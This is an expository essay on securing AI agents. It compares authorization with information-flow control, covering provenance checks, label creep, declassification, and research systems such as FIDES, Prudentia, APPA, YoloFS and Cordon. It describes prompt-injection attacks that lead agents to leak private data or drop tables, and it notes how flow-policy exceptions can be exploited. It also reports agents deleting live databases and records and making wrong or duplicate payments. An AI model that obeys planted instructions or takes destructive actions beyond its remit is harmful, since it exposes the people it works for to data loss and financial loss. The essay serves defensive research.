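Computer security researchers once had a version of this dispute over business software. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper comparing military and commercial security. They argued that earlier research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected the integrity that businesses cared about. They concluded that a lattice model was "not sufficient to characterize integrity policies", and that integrity needed mechanisms of its own. Their paper led to a workshop that October, and Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) collected the discussions and replies in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

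Clark and Wilson took two ideas from accounting, the well-formed transaction and separation of duty. In a well-formed transaction, users change important data only through programs certified to take it from one valid state to another, as double-entry bookkeeping records both sides of a transaction or neither. Under separation of duty, different people request a purchase, order it, receive it and authorize the payment, so that no one can commit fraud alone. The computer enforces this with a list of triples, each naming a user, a program and the data that the program may change on that user's behalf.

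A well-formed version of pay_invoice would accept only an invoice number. It would read the amount from the record, refuse if the firm had already paid, and mark the invoice as paid in the same step that committed the payment. The assistant couldn't pay £12,400, because it would have nowhere to enter the figure. If it repeated the call after a time-out, the second call would do nothing. These protections come from the design of the operation, and they would work equally well against a human clerk's mistakes.

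In a paper for the workshop, William Murray of Ernst & Whinney described AAS, a business system that followed the Clark-Wilson model's rules before the model existed. When a user typed a customer number, AAS displayed the customer's name and address for checking. Before saving a transaction, it summarised the effect and asked the user to confirm. An agent might notice an extra zero in such a summary, although it would be checking for its own mistake.

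AAS also had a list of permissions that no one person should hold together. Its developers meant the list as guidance for managers, but audits found too many exceptions, so they made the system enforce it.

Two replies defended the lattice. In *Using mandatory integrity to enforce 'commercial' security*, Lee (1988) proposed one integrity category for each job, such as cashier, and one for each type of protected data, such as the cash account. A cashier's ordinary programs carry only the cashier category, so they can't write to the cash account. To change it, the cashier has to run what Lee calls a partially trusted program, which may accept input marked "cashier" and write to the cash account. Even if this program is faulty, it can damage only the types of data named in its label.

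William Shockley of Gemini Computers argued that lattices did have a place in commercial security. In his design, a program's label encodes which data items it may handle, so hostile code can't reach anything else once it is running. Before the program starts, a trusted login routine looks up the user, program and data in a database of permitted triples.

Lee and Shockley made a good case that existing lattice systems could enforce much of what Clark and Wilson wanted, but both specified the policy outside the lattice. Shockley's database of triples is a table of permissions. Lee's partially trusted programs are endorsers, since they turn a cashier's input into changes to the cash account. He gives them that power only after someone certifies that they work correctly. Neither system could check whether a certified program paid the right amount.

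Lee's categories also fit some business rules badly. He deals with conflicts of duty by never giving one person two conflicting jobs. A small firm might prefer to let any of its three clerks prepare or approve payments, provided that nobody approves a payment they prepared. A fixed label on each clerk can't express this rule, because whether a clerk may approve a payment depends on who prepared it.

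Donn Parker and Peter Neumann, who summarised the workshop, wrote that by the end participants saw the two approaches as broadly compatible. In their account, the military criteria addressed the security of the operating system underneath an application, while Clark and Wilson were generally concerned with integrity "in the application itself". The participants considered the Clark-Wilson model a useful first approximation, though incomplete and not entirely consistent.

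### Flow rules that look inside the application

Flow policies can extend beyond an application. Data Flow Control, a system from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, tracks data between individual rows of a database. It grew out of the work by Summers and colleagues.

DAPLab's main example is an agent that prepares a tax return. The database has a full table of receipts and an empty table of expenses. For each receipt, the agent must add an expense and state what percentage of it was for business. Under US tax law, only half the cost of a meal is deductible, but the agent tries to claim more.

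Conventional controls handle this badly. An access rule can't hide the meal receipts, because the agent has to read every receipt to do its job. A check on the expenses table can't determine whether an expense was a meal, because that information is in the receipts table. The database needs to record which receipt each expense came from.

Database researchers call this information provenance. In the definition given by *Data Flow Control* (2026), the full paper on the system, an input row belongs to the provenance of an output row if it contributes to that row's existence or value. The rule for meals applies whenever a query reads from the receipts table and writes to the expenses table. Each new expense must then satisfy:

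the receipt's category is not "meal", or the expense's business use is at most 50%

If an expense fails, the system leaves it out and warns the agent. Another rule requires every expense to derive from the receipt with the same identifying number. If the agent types in an expense whose values happen to match a real receipt, the system cancels the whole query, because the agent didn't derive the row from the receipt. This is a true flow rule, since it treats identical rows differently depending on where they came from.

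DAPLab also tested whether a language model could do the checking instead. The researchers gave two leading models the tax rule, a query and its results, and asked whether the query broke the rule. They used ten queries per setting, five of them acceptable. The best accuracy was 50%, which GPT-5.5 achieved by rejecting every query. The test was small and newer models might do better, but checking a rule this simple doesn't require a model's judgement.

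*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that recording complete provenance can make a query more than 10,000 times slower. Data Flow Control avoids this by rewriting each query so that the check runs as part of it. In a standard benchmark on five database engines, the added overhead was close to zero. Engines also rearrange a query's steps to save time, and the rules have to mean the same thing however the query is run. Each rule therefore depends only on which input rows contributed to a result, not on the order in which the engine combined them.

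Rules of this kind could catch two of the accounts assistant's failures. For failure B, the firm could require each payment to equal the amount on the invoice it derives from. For failure C, it could use the kind of rule that Summers and colleagues wrote for user accounts, and let an invoice's status change only from "unpaid" to "paid". The invoice would already be marked as paid when the assistant attempted the second payment, so the update would fail. As with any invariant, these rules would protect the firm's money only if no payment went out until the database had accepted the change.

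Summers and colleagues are therefore right that some wrong actions are easiest to describe as bad flows. With provenance, the system can determine which receipt to compare with which expense, which it can't do with permissions on whole tables. But the 50% limit comes from tax law, and somebody had to write it into a rule about those two tables. Likewise, "unpaid" and "paid" describe how this firm handles its invoices. Some rules require less knowledge of the application, such as a requirement that every published statistic draw on at least three people. Even then, someone has to specify which tables are about people and which results count as published.

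The rules also depend on accurate data. If the shop's receipt lists a birthday dinner as "supplies", the meal rule won't apply. If the agent claims that 40% of a family lunch was for business, the expense passes, even if nobody discussed work. Data Flow Control lets a rule call a language model for judgements like these. *Environment Steering* (2026) points out that this makes only the judgement uncertain, because the system still decides mechanically when to apply the rule and which data to check.

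Failure D, the deleted supplier record, is harder to redescribe as a forbidden flow. The early version by Summers and colleagues covers queries that read or update data, and DAPLab's tax rules apply to rows that an agent inserts or updates. A deletion produces no new row whose origins the system could check. Summers and colleagues do discuss an agent that drops a table, but that agent is following an instruction a merchant hid in a description of matcha tea. Their remedy is to keep unchecked text out of the agent's prompt. This would not stop an agent that deletes Harlow's record while tidying up, because that agent has read no such text.

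DAPLab acknowledged another gap in the original Data Flow Control, which checked one database query at a time. An agent could copy receipts into a temporary table and then into the expenses table without triggering the rule. *Environment Steering* extends the system to cover an agent's proposed actions. It represents the agent's run as a set of tables, traces the data flows visible to the software around the model, and explains any violation so that the agent can try again. Because actions have their own table, a developer could presumably write a rule that stops delete_record from removing any supplier with invoices on file. The rule would name an operation, an object and a condition, as an ordinary authorization rule does.

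## What is decided when a flow policy makes an exception?

An agent's context label can only get stricter as the agent reads, so a flow policy without exceptions tends to block a long task partway through. Practical systems therefore allow some data flows that the labels forbid. Someone has to decide which ones to allow, and that decision often amounts to authorizing an action.

### Why labels only get stricter

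Suppose the accounts assistant starts with a context that a set of people R₀ may read. It then reads *n* documents, whose permitted readers are S₁ to Sₙ. The people who may read anything it writes afterwards are:

Rₙ = R₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

A new document can remove people from this set but never add anyone. If reading the ledger removes Dev, nothing the assistant reads later can add him back. Integrity works the same way, since reading trusted documents can't make an untrusted context trusted again. Researchers call this tightening "label creep".

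*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that further reading can never unblock a call that failed because of its recipients or a lack of trust. In a firm with 20 staff and two levels of trust, a context label can tighten at most 21 times, after which nobody may read what the assistant writes and nothing it does counts as trusted.

The speed of label creep depends partly on how a system divides its work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this with a simulation that used no language models. They generated 1,000 random tasks, each made up of 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. They then shared out each task among a team of agents and marked some of the calls as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received data from an agent that already carried the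 sensitive label, carried it from then on. The researchers measured the loss of usefulness as:

loss = (calls that introduce sensitive data or occur under a sensitive label) ÷ (all calls)

With five agents, the loss was lower in denser networks, where more pairs of agents could communicate directly. Across nine network layouts, the Spearman correlation between density and loss reached −0.96, so ranking the layouts by density almost exactly reversed their ranking by loss. In a sparse network, data often passes through agents that don't need it, and each of them picks up the label.

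Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialist agents, such as one for banking, also helped. Using more agents helped too, because each has its own context, but it adds connections to monitor. Linking every pair takes 10 connections for 5 agents and 190 for 20.

The loss remained in every layout, even when each task had an ideal network, with direct links only where one agent needed another's result. Gregory and colleagues conclude that better design has to be combined with a way to relax labels. Their measure overstates the problem because it counts every sensitive call as a loss, even those a real policy would allow. They also haven't yet tested real agents. But the basic limit comes from the tasks themselves, because a later step that needs confidential data will get the label however the agents are arranged.

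More precise tracking could also help. Costa and colleagues describe how to identify which messages influenced a model's answer, regenerate the answer from those messages alone, and give the new answer only those messages' labels. This avoids some unnecessary restrictions, but it can't help when the task needs the restricted message.

### Releasing data and trusting data

*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) describes two kinds of exception. Declassification relaxes the limits on who may read data. Endorsement treats data as more trustworthy than the sources that influenced it. A firm declassifies information when it publishes its total sales without the invoices behind them. It endorses information when a manager checks a stranger's email and tells the assistant to act on it.

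Agents need exceptions to flow policies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of an agent that has to follow documentation from outside the organisation, which a strict policy would treat as untrusted. The paper describes endorsement as trusting selected data "for a defined purpose" rather than for everything.

An attacker may try to exploit an exception. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, illustrate the danger with one line of code:

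p := u × s

Here s is secret, p is public, and u is a number that an attacker can change. If u is zero, p is zero too, and anyone who sees it learns nothing about s. If the attacker changes u to one, the program publishes the secret.

Robust declassification rules this out. It requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers state it by comparing attackers:

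for every attacker *A* who can change untrusted data, there is an attacker *A*′ who cannot, such that the program with *A* behaves the same as the program with *A*′

"Behaves" covers both what the program does and what the attacker learns. In practice, the rule for agents is that untrusted data may not trigger a release. The GitHub attack breaks this rule because a stranger's issue causes an agent to publish private material.

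A matching condition, transparent endorsement, lets a system endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could already read everything that went into it. Kanniwadi and Myers give the example of a sealed-bid auction in which Bob sets his bid to Alice's plus one without seeing hers. An agent could fall for the same trick if it collected sealed quotes from suppliers and one of them wrote, "Our price is £1 less than the lowest other quote." A program that satisfies both conditions has nonmalleable information flow.

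Untrusted text also shouldn't be able to endorse itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives formal rules for labels in agent conversations. Under these rules, an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data led the program to make it. Endorsement can't lower confidentiality, so a password labeled secret keeps that label after someone vouches for its source.

These rules let security reviewers concentrate on the exceptions. Kanniwadi and Myers prove that, in programs their checker accepts, anything a powerful attacker can achieve, a weaker one could also achieve by interacting with the program only at its exceptions. The result applies to programs in a small formal language, where a reviewer can find every exception in the code, whereas an agent may ask for an exception that nobody foresaw.

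In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands classify policies for releasing data by what is released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They place robust declassification under "who" because it limits an attacker's control over the release. They also note that every release is robust if there is no active attacker. An agent that sends the ledger to the wrong person by its own mistake, with no attacker involved, therefore satisfies robust declassification.

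### A messaging policy that assumes the agent meant it

This gap appears in the sample policy that Microsoft published for SendMessageToChannel, a tool that posts messages in its workplace chat service, Teams. The policy works through these conditions in order:

1. If the agent composed the call in a trusted context, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, if every member of the channel may read the content, allow the message.
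3. Otherwise, ask the user, and list the members who would gain access to the content.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to post a summary of the ledger in the accounts channel. Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only people who may read the ledger, and they are also the only members of that channel. The assistant has read nothing except the request and the ledger, so its context is trusted. It then picks the wrong channel, whose members are Ben, Chloe and Dev. The policy could find the problem by removing the permitted readers from the list of members:

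{Ben, Chloe, Dev} − {Ana, Ben, Chloe} = {Dev}

The third condition would trigger a warning to the bookkeeper that Dev is about to see the summary, but the policy never evaluates it because the first condition has already allowed the message. Confidential information then reaches someone who isn't allowed to read it, which is the sort of harm that flow control should be best at preventing.

In Microsoft's example, if the firm labelled its employees' emails as trusted and used this policy, Alex's agent could likewise send the early sales figures to Marco without asking.

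As in FIDES, the first condition assumes that a release from a trusted context is intentional. But even without an attacker, the release may be the model's mistake rather than something the user wanted. Microsoft warns designers in the same post that a model's mistake can do anything a prompt could make the agent do.

The condition exists for a good reason, though. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send the summary to the firm's outside auditor, who isn't on the ledger's list of readers. The request is a decision to release the information, and asking again would be a nuisance. A stricter policy would check the readers first and ask the bookkeeper to confirm the messages to both Dev and the auditor. To allow only the message to the auditor, the system would need a record of what the bookkeeper had asked for. The labels don't contain that information, because both messages come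 from a trusted context and go to someone who isn't on the list.

A narrower exception could distinguish them. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which each permission to release data covers one sender, one recipient and one exact message, and the agent can use it only once. The permission also depends on the version of the source data and the policy in force. Permission to send the summary to the auditor would therefore not let the agent send it to Dev. This is a careful way to declassify data, but it is also very close to ordinary authorization.

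Some systems leave the decision to a language model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes one that sorts recipients into trusted, untrusted and unknown. Before sensitive records go to an unknown recipient, a model compares the outgoing text with the records. It can recognise a paraphrase that a search for matching words would miss, but the release then depends on its judgement. Agent libOS is more cautious because a model's assessment can block a release or refer it to someone else, but can't approve one.

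### What one bit can decide

FIDES also allows exceptions based on how much information an answer can carry. It adds a data type to each label and ranks the types by capacity, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three. A policy may allow an untrusted answer to influence a protected action if the answer is small enough.

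The limit takes a lot of power away from an attacker, because one bit can't hold a new instruction, an email address or an account number. In the meeting request example, a malicious email can affect whether the agent creates a calendar event, but it can't make the planning model send the ledger to a stranger. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks didn't need them, so the results don't show how well the exception works.

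Zhou and Zhang point out that restricting the form of an answer doesn't establish what its source is authorized to decide. In their example, a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only yes or no. That one-bit answer can determine whether a confidential document leaves the organisation, so they conclude that the system must also check whether the source has the authority to give that approval.

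The accounts assistant could make a similar mistake without releasing anything. Suppose a stranger writes that Harlow's record is a duplicate. The planning model asks the isolated model whether the email confirms this, gets the answer "yes", and deletes the record. Let *D*(yes) and *D*(no) be the damage that follows each answer. Limiting the answer to one bit means that there are only two possible outcomes, but it puts no limit on:

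*D*(yes) − *D*(no)

By contrast, the assistant could archive a 5,000-word letter from the same stranger without doing any harm. The amount of information limits how precisely an attacker can steer an agent, but it doesn't measure how much harm could result.

Small disclosures can also add up. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a rule that lets a shop record at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits to record can get a full 16-digit number after four purchases. Answers from untrusted data can add up in the same way. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so 27 yes-or-no answers are enough to specify it. An agent is unlikely to ask 27 such questions by chance, but a policy that checks each answer separately would allow them all.

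*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests more refined labels that estimate how much each output reveals about the labelled data behind it. This could reduce label creep by removing restrictions from outputs that reveal almost nothing. But the labels would still measure only the amount of information, so a "yes" would count as one bit whether it approved a lunch or a merger.

### Trusting an email or approving a payment

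Prudentia, the system by Kolluri and colleagues that shows the planning model the labels and policies, also lets a user endorse data. Before the model opens a hidden variable, it has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make next. It can then either ask the user to endorse the contents before opening the variable, or open it without endorsement, which makes the context untrusted.

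An endorsement can replace many approvals. Suppose an untrusted email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a consequential tool call. If the model opens the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve all ten calls. Endorsing the email keeps the context trusted, so the agent can work through the list after one interruption.

An endorsement allows the assistant to trust the email, while an approval allows one particular call. Suppose the fifth item is to pay Harlow £1,240, and the assistant misreads it and tries to pay £12,400. A user who approves each call has a chance to notice the wrong amount. If the user endorsed the email instead, they may have been right to trust it, but they won't see the payment before it goes out.

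Prudentia has no corresponding option to declassify data. Kolluri and colleagues considered one but left it out because whether to release private information often depends heavily on the situation. They thought it better to have people judge individual tool calls than to relax the label on the data. The same argument could apply to payments and deletions, whose acceptability also depends on the situation.

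The next table extends the earlier GPT-5 comparison of FIDES and Prudentia on AgentDojo to three older models. The first two columns of figures show how many times each system needed a person across all the tasks it completed, and the last two show the share of tasks it completed without a person. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Requests, FIDES | Requests, Prudentia | Completed alone, FIDES | Completed alone, Prudentia |
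|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

Prudentia did worse than FIDES with GPT-4o, the oldest model, and much better with GPT-5. Planning around a policy seems to require a capable model, so current models may benefit even more. However, the extra planning raised the average cost of a banking task with GPT-4o to 3.9 cents, compared with 1.5 cents under FIDES.

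The researchers also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit while attackers plant instructions in the pages. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no human approvals, whereas the ordinary agent would have needed between one and four per test on average. But the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading any untrusted text, so it needed no exceptions.

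### Finding another way to finish a blocked task

APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, helps an agent continue after a policy blocks a call. It reports which of these routes are available:

- **Complete a missing step.** The agent might have to log a legal clearance before it sends contract terms to a client.
- **Get a ruling on the call.** A fixed rule, a person or another model decides whether this exact call may go ahead.
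- **Clean the data.** An approved program might remove personal details from a document before the agent sends it.
- **Use a temporary branch.** A copy of the conversation reads the restricted material and returns only a short answer in a format fixed beforehand, so the main conversation can keep its label.

Unlike an endorsement, a ruling in Prudentia changes no labels and covers only one call. If a manager approves a message to a client, the agent can't use that approval for a second message. The branch resembles the isolated model in FIDES, and its fixed format has the weakness described earlier. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised branch can return a false answer in the correct format. Whoever sets up the system must decide whether to trust the branch.

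APPA and several alternatives were tested in 6,600 runs on two benchmarks. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with APPA's protections on, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, the model and the prompt. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks, agents with APPA completed 88% to 90% of runs. Agents without enforcement completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of their runs.

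The protected agent completed far more runs when it could recover from a blocked call. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of the Bench-Corp runs, compared with 56.5% without temporary branches and 35% without the suggested routes. No attacks succeeded in any of these versions.

APPA also did much better on Bench-Corp than two configurations based on FIDES, which completed 36% to 46% of runs. But this comparison isn't a fair test of flow control in general, because Kravchenko and colleagues designed the benchmark to exercise APPA's features, and the FIDES policies they wrote omitted several rules the tasks needed. On the other benchmark, AgentThreatBench, both FIDES configurations completed more tasks than APPA with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, although they let some attacks through.

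APPA should reduce how often an agent has to stop and ask, because three of its four routes don't require anyone's approval and a fixed rule can decide the other. However, the tests measured completed tasks, not requests to people, so they don't show how much human attention APPA saves or how that compares with Prudentia.

Many of the rules in Bench-Corp concern actions. One task requires outside approval before the agent records a bank transfer. Another lets the agent send a release announcement only once. Somebody had to write these rules for the applications, so the good results support combining flow control with ordinary authorization.

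Like other flow systems, APPA misses harmful calls that break no rule. The overpayment in failure B comes from a trusted context, so APPA would request a ruling only if someone had configured pay_invoice to require one. Failure C, the duplicate payment, looks easier to prevent, because APPA keeps a record of completed actions and a developer could forbid a payment if the record already contained one for the same invoice.

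But APPA records an action only when the tool reports success. In failure C, the first payment goes through but the call times out, so the record contains no payment and the rule allows a second. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. To enforce a rule that an action happens only once, the system would have to find out whether the first request succeeded, or the payment service would have to recognise the second as a repeat.

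## If the agent works on a copy, is the transfer out the only thing to authorize?

When the accounts assistant deletes Harlow's record, a flow policy has little to check, because nothing leaves the accounting application. If the assistant is instead working on a copy of the firm's records, the deletion harms nobody. The firm loses the record only if the assistant's changes go back into the real database, and a flow policy can control that transfer of data.

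Having the assistant work on a copy provides the strongest practical argument for reducing authorization to information-flow policy. The assistant can do anything to its copy of the firm's data, but the real data stays the same until someone replaces it with the copy. A message or payment also has to leave the sandbox before it affects anyone. If every consequential effect is a transfer out, the firm can let the assistant work freely inside the sandbox and authorize only the transfers, without listing the acceptable operations for each application.

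Engineers call this staging, and some already recommend it as a permission system. The blog post *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model* (tianpan.co) gives the example of GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The agent works in a temporary environment and can save its changes only to branches (separate versions of the code) whose names begin with "copilot/", so it can never write to the main version.

### Undo for agents

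In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and checking the results afterwards. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action, just as it is easier to judge a cake by tasting it than by reading the recipe. They conceded that checking the process might be better for an audit report.

The GoEx system offered two ways to undo a change to a database. It could ask the model to write a reverse operation, which might be wrong. Or it could keep the database transaction open until the user committed it or rolled it back. This was slower but guaranteed that the change could be undone. For deleted email, its designers suggested saving a copy first. They had no remedy for sent email, so GoEx limited which services the agent could reach.

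Two years later, the undo features in coding agents still had large gaps, according to an early draft by Zhong and colleagues that compares six products. In Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot, rollback covered only changes made with the built-in editing tools, so it did not restore files the agent deleted with a shell command. Codex had no rollback.

### How YoloFS works

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of agents misusing files, designed YoloFS, a Linux filesystem, to close these gaps. It sits between an agent and all the user's files, so it detects the effect of every command on them, however the agent phrases the command.

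1. **Staging.** When the agent changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store. The agent sees the new version from then on, while the real file stays as it was. To delete a file, YoloFS only records that the agent should no longer see it.
2. **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS records the current state and tells the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The later history remains available in case going back was a mistake.
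3. **Commit.** At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and decides whether to commit them, discard them or leave them staged. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access to files, using what Zhong and colleagues call progressive permission. Suppose the agent builds a program that depends on a malicious package, and the package tries to read the user's SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers. YoloFS pauses the package and asks the user about that file. The user can refuse once or set a rule for the future. A rule can allow all access, forbid it, allow only reading, or make YoloFS ask before writing or before any access.

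These rules name an object and an operation, so even this design keeps a small access matrix. But the user doesn't have to complete it before the agent starts.

### What the agent noticed, and what it missed

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 11 tasks, the user asked for something routine, such as checking or formatting code, but the command for it also did hidden damage. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose source code the agent couldn't see.

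Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user for guidance in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for damage. In one task, it saw that a formatting command had deleted two documentation files. It went back to the previous snapshot, read the script and concluded that the script was not a legitimate formatter.

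In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent treated the deletion as a normal part of deployment.
- An installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults. The agent judged the new settings safe.
- A program for repairing settings reset two files. The agent took the changes for the repairs it had asked for.

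The real files were still intact, because the changes were only staged. Zhong and colleagues therefore call these cases "user-correctable", but they didn't test whether users would correct them. A user who saw a folder disappear during deployment might accept the same explanation the agent did. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easier to spot than in a large project.

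The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's requests without reducing its success rate. The count includes only requests the agent needed answered before it could continue. It leaves out the final review, so the test doesn't show how much of the user's time YoloFS saves overall.

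### Branches of a database

Some databases similarly let a user create a writable branch, which shares its unchanged data with the original and so needs much less storage than a full copy. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a customer database. The agent adds the new column on one branch and fills it in on another. When nearly every customer lands in the lowest tier, it abandons the second branch, starts another from the first, and merges the version that passes its tests.

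Neon, one of the systems tested, keeps a log of changes and can start a branch from any past position it retains in that log. Branching can therefore both isolate an agent's changes and recover data from before a mistake. If the agent that wiped a live database through Prisma had been able to reach only a branch, the developer's site would have survived the wipe.

Agents already use branches and rollbacks heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents using Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. But the technology is still immature. Ang and colleagues found that Neon took 25 times as long as its competitor Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. These delays matter most for agents that explore thousands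 of alternatives, whereas an accounts assistant might need only one branch per task.

### Who reads the change?

Once the assistant has finished, the firm has to decide whether to commit its copy. Under the reduction, the rule would be:

allow the commit ⇔ L(*d*′) → L(*d*)

As with single tool calls, a trusted label allows the commit whether the assistant has corrected one invoice or deleted half the suppliers, so someone still has to check whether the new version is right.

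Staging makes that job easier. In one test by Zhong and colleagues, Codex asked a user to approve a long shell command, full of error handling, whose only effect was to change one word in one file. The changed word is much easier to judge than the command. A user can also review a whole session at once, and nothing is lost meanwhile.

But a session can produce more changes than anyone will read. In a performance test based on work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS committed more than 100,000 files. Most were probably by-products of building the software, but a reviewer would need a way to find the few that mattered. People or programs still have to make the authorization decision, though staging gives them a good place to do it.

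### An outbox for messages and payments

YoloFS stages only files. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, extend the idea to effects outside the computer, which brings it closer to the claim that every effect is a transfer. Their system, Cordon, keeps local changes in a shadow copy and puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It also tracks which data influenced each one. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole task before committing any changes or sending anything. Its rule for a task T is:

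commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

E stands for outgoing effects, W for local writes, and D for local deletions. C contains the user's current intent, the authority granted to the agent, and the system's policy. A valid task must therefore satisfy more than a rule about where data may go.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows they built around the kinds of risk it is meant to catch. An unprotected agent caused harm in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products prevented the harm in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. Many of the harms were flow violations, such as putting a secret from a log file into a message. Cordon also stopped mass deletions inside a folder the agent was allowed to use, but it did so by limiting the number of deletions. That limit is a rule about the operation, and it would probably let the assistant delete Harlow's record, which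 is only one deletion.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether a system can reverse or delay them. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The paper's system makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email until the other steps have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

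In 500 trials where the email should not have gone out, the system sent none. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email, it sent 300. The protection therefore depends on someone knowing what each tool does and classifying it correctly, which is some of the work the reduction was supposed to avoid. Mohammadi and colleagues rely on a separate check to decide whether an action makes sense, and say their system can be combined with flow control.

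An outbox can also hold an action only until the agent needs the result. In the meantime, the agent gets a placeholder reply that the message is waiting to be sent. If the accounts assistant needs to ask Harlow whether an invoice is still open, someone has to release the question before the assistant can continue.

### What nobody can take back

Classical planning theory, which *POLAR* (2026) uses to assess agents' tool calls, gives a simple definition of a reversible action. An action *a* is reversible if some later sequence of actions π restores the original state:

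π(*a*(*d*)) = *d*

For a deleted supplier record, π could be a single step that restores the record from an earlier version. For a payment, the original state includes the money in other people's bank accounts, which the firm can't change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about payments and sent messages, which often have "no literal undo" because the agent doesn't own what it has changed.

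*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have saved the earlier state, the person or agent must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A backup can satisfy the first condition, but restoring it doesn't erase what an outsider has already learned from the firm's ledger.

A draft classification of 536 tools that agents can use lists 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of AI, his ratings matched the draft for only 75, and most of his other ratings were more severe. The exact share of irreversible tools is uncertain, but they are clearly not rare.

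The next table applies staging to the accounts assistant's four failures, assuming the firm uses both a copy of its records and an outbox.

| Failure | Before the change takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A. Ledger sent to a stranger | A flow check can block the email | The stranger has the ledger |
| B. £12,400 paid | Someone can compare the amount with the invoice | Harlow would have to return £11,160 |
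| C. Invoice paid twice | The outbox can recognise the second payment as a repeat | Harlow would have to return £1,240 |
| D. Harlow's record deleted | The firm can discard the deletion | The firm can restore the record |

Only failure A needs a flow check. Staging works best for failure D, because the firm can recover even if nobody notices the deletion before the commit. Ordinary flow labels miss this failure. The outbox provides a last chance to catch failures B and C, but someone has to supply a rule or look at the payment.

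The accounting application would also have to record a payment and send it in separate steps. If pay_invoice marks the invoice as paid and transfers the money in one step, running it on a copy of the database still sends real money. *Agentic Data Environments* describes the same difficulty with an agent that files tax returns, where a single step both writes data and submits a legally binding document.

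The PocketOS deletion shows that working on a copy can give false reassurance. A copied file containing a Railway token is as dangerous as the original, because the token still works. The volume the agent deleted was at Railway, outside any copy of the company's files.

Undo can cause new damage. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always roll back an agent's context, but can only partly roll back the outside world. Suppose the assistant pays Harlow and the firm then restores both the assistant and its copy to the previous snapshot. The assistant now has no record of the payment, so it may pay again, which is failure C with a different cause. In the Atomix tests, a system that recovered from errors by restoring a checkpoint and repeating the steps sent 200 of the 500 emails that should not have gone out.

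### Copies that go stale, and sandboxes that people switch off

While the assistant works on its copy, other people keep using the real records. Suppose the copy dates from Monday, and Ben pays Harlow's invoice himself on Tuesday. On Wednesday the copy still lists the invoice as unpaid, so the assistant puts a payment in the outbox. The amount and payee are correct, but the payment is a duplicate.

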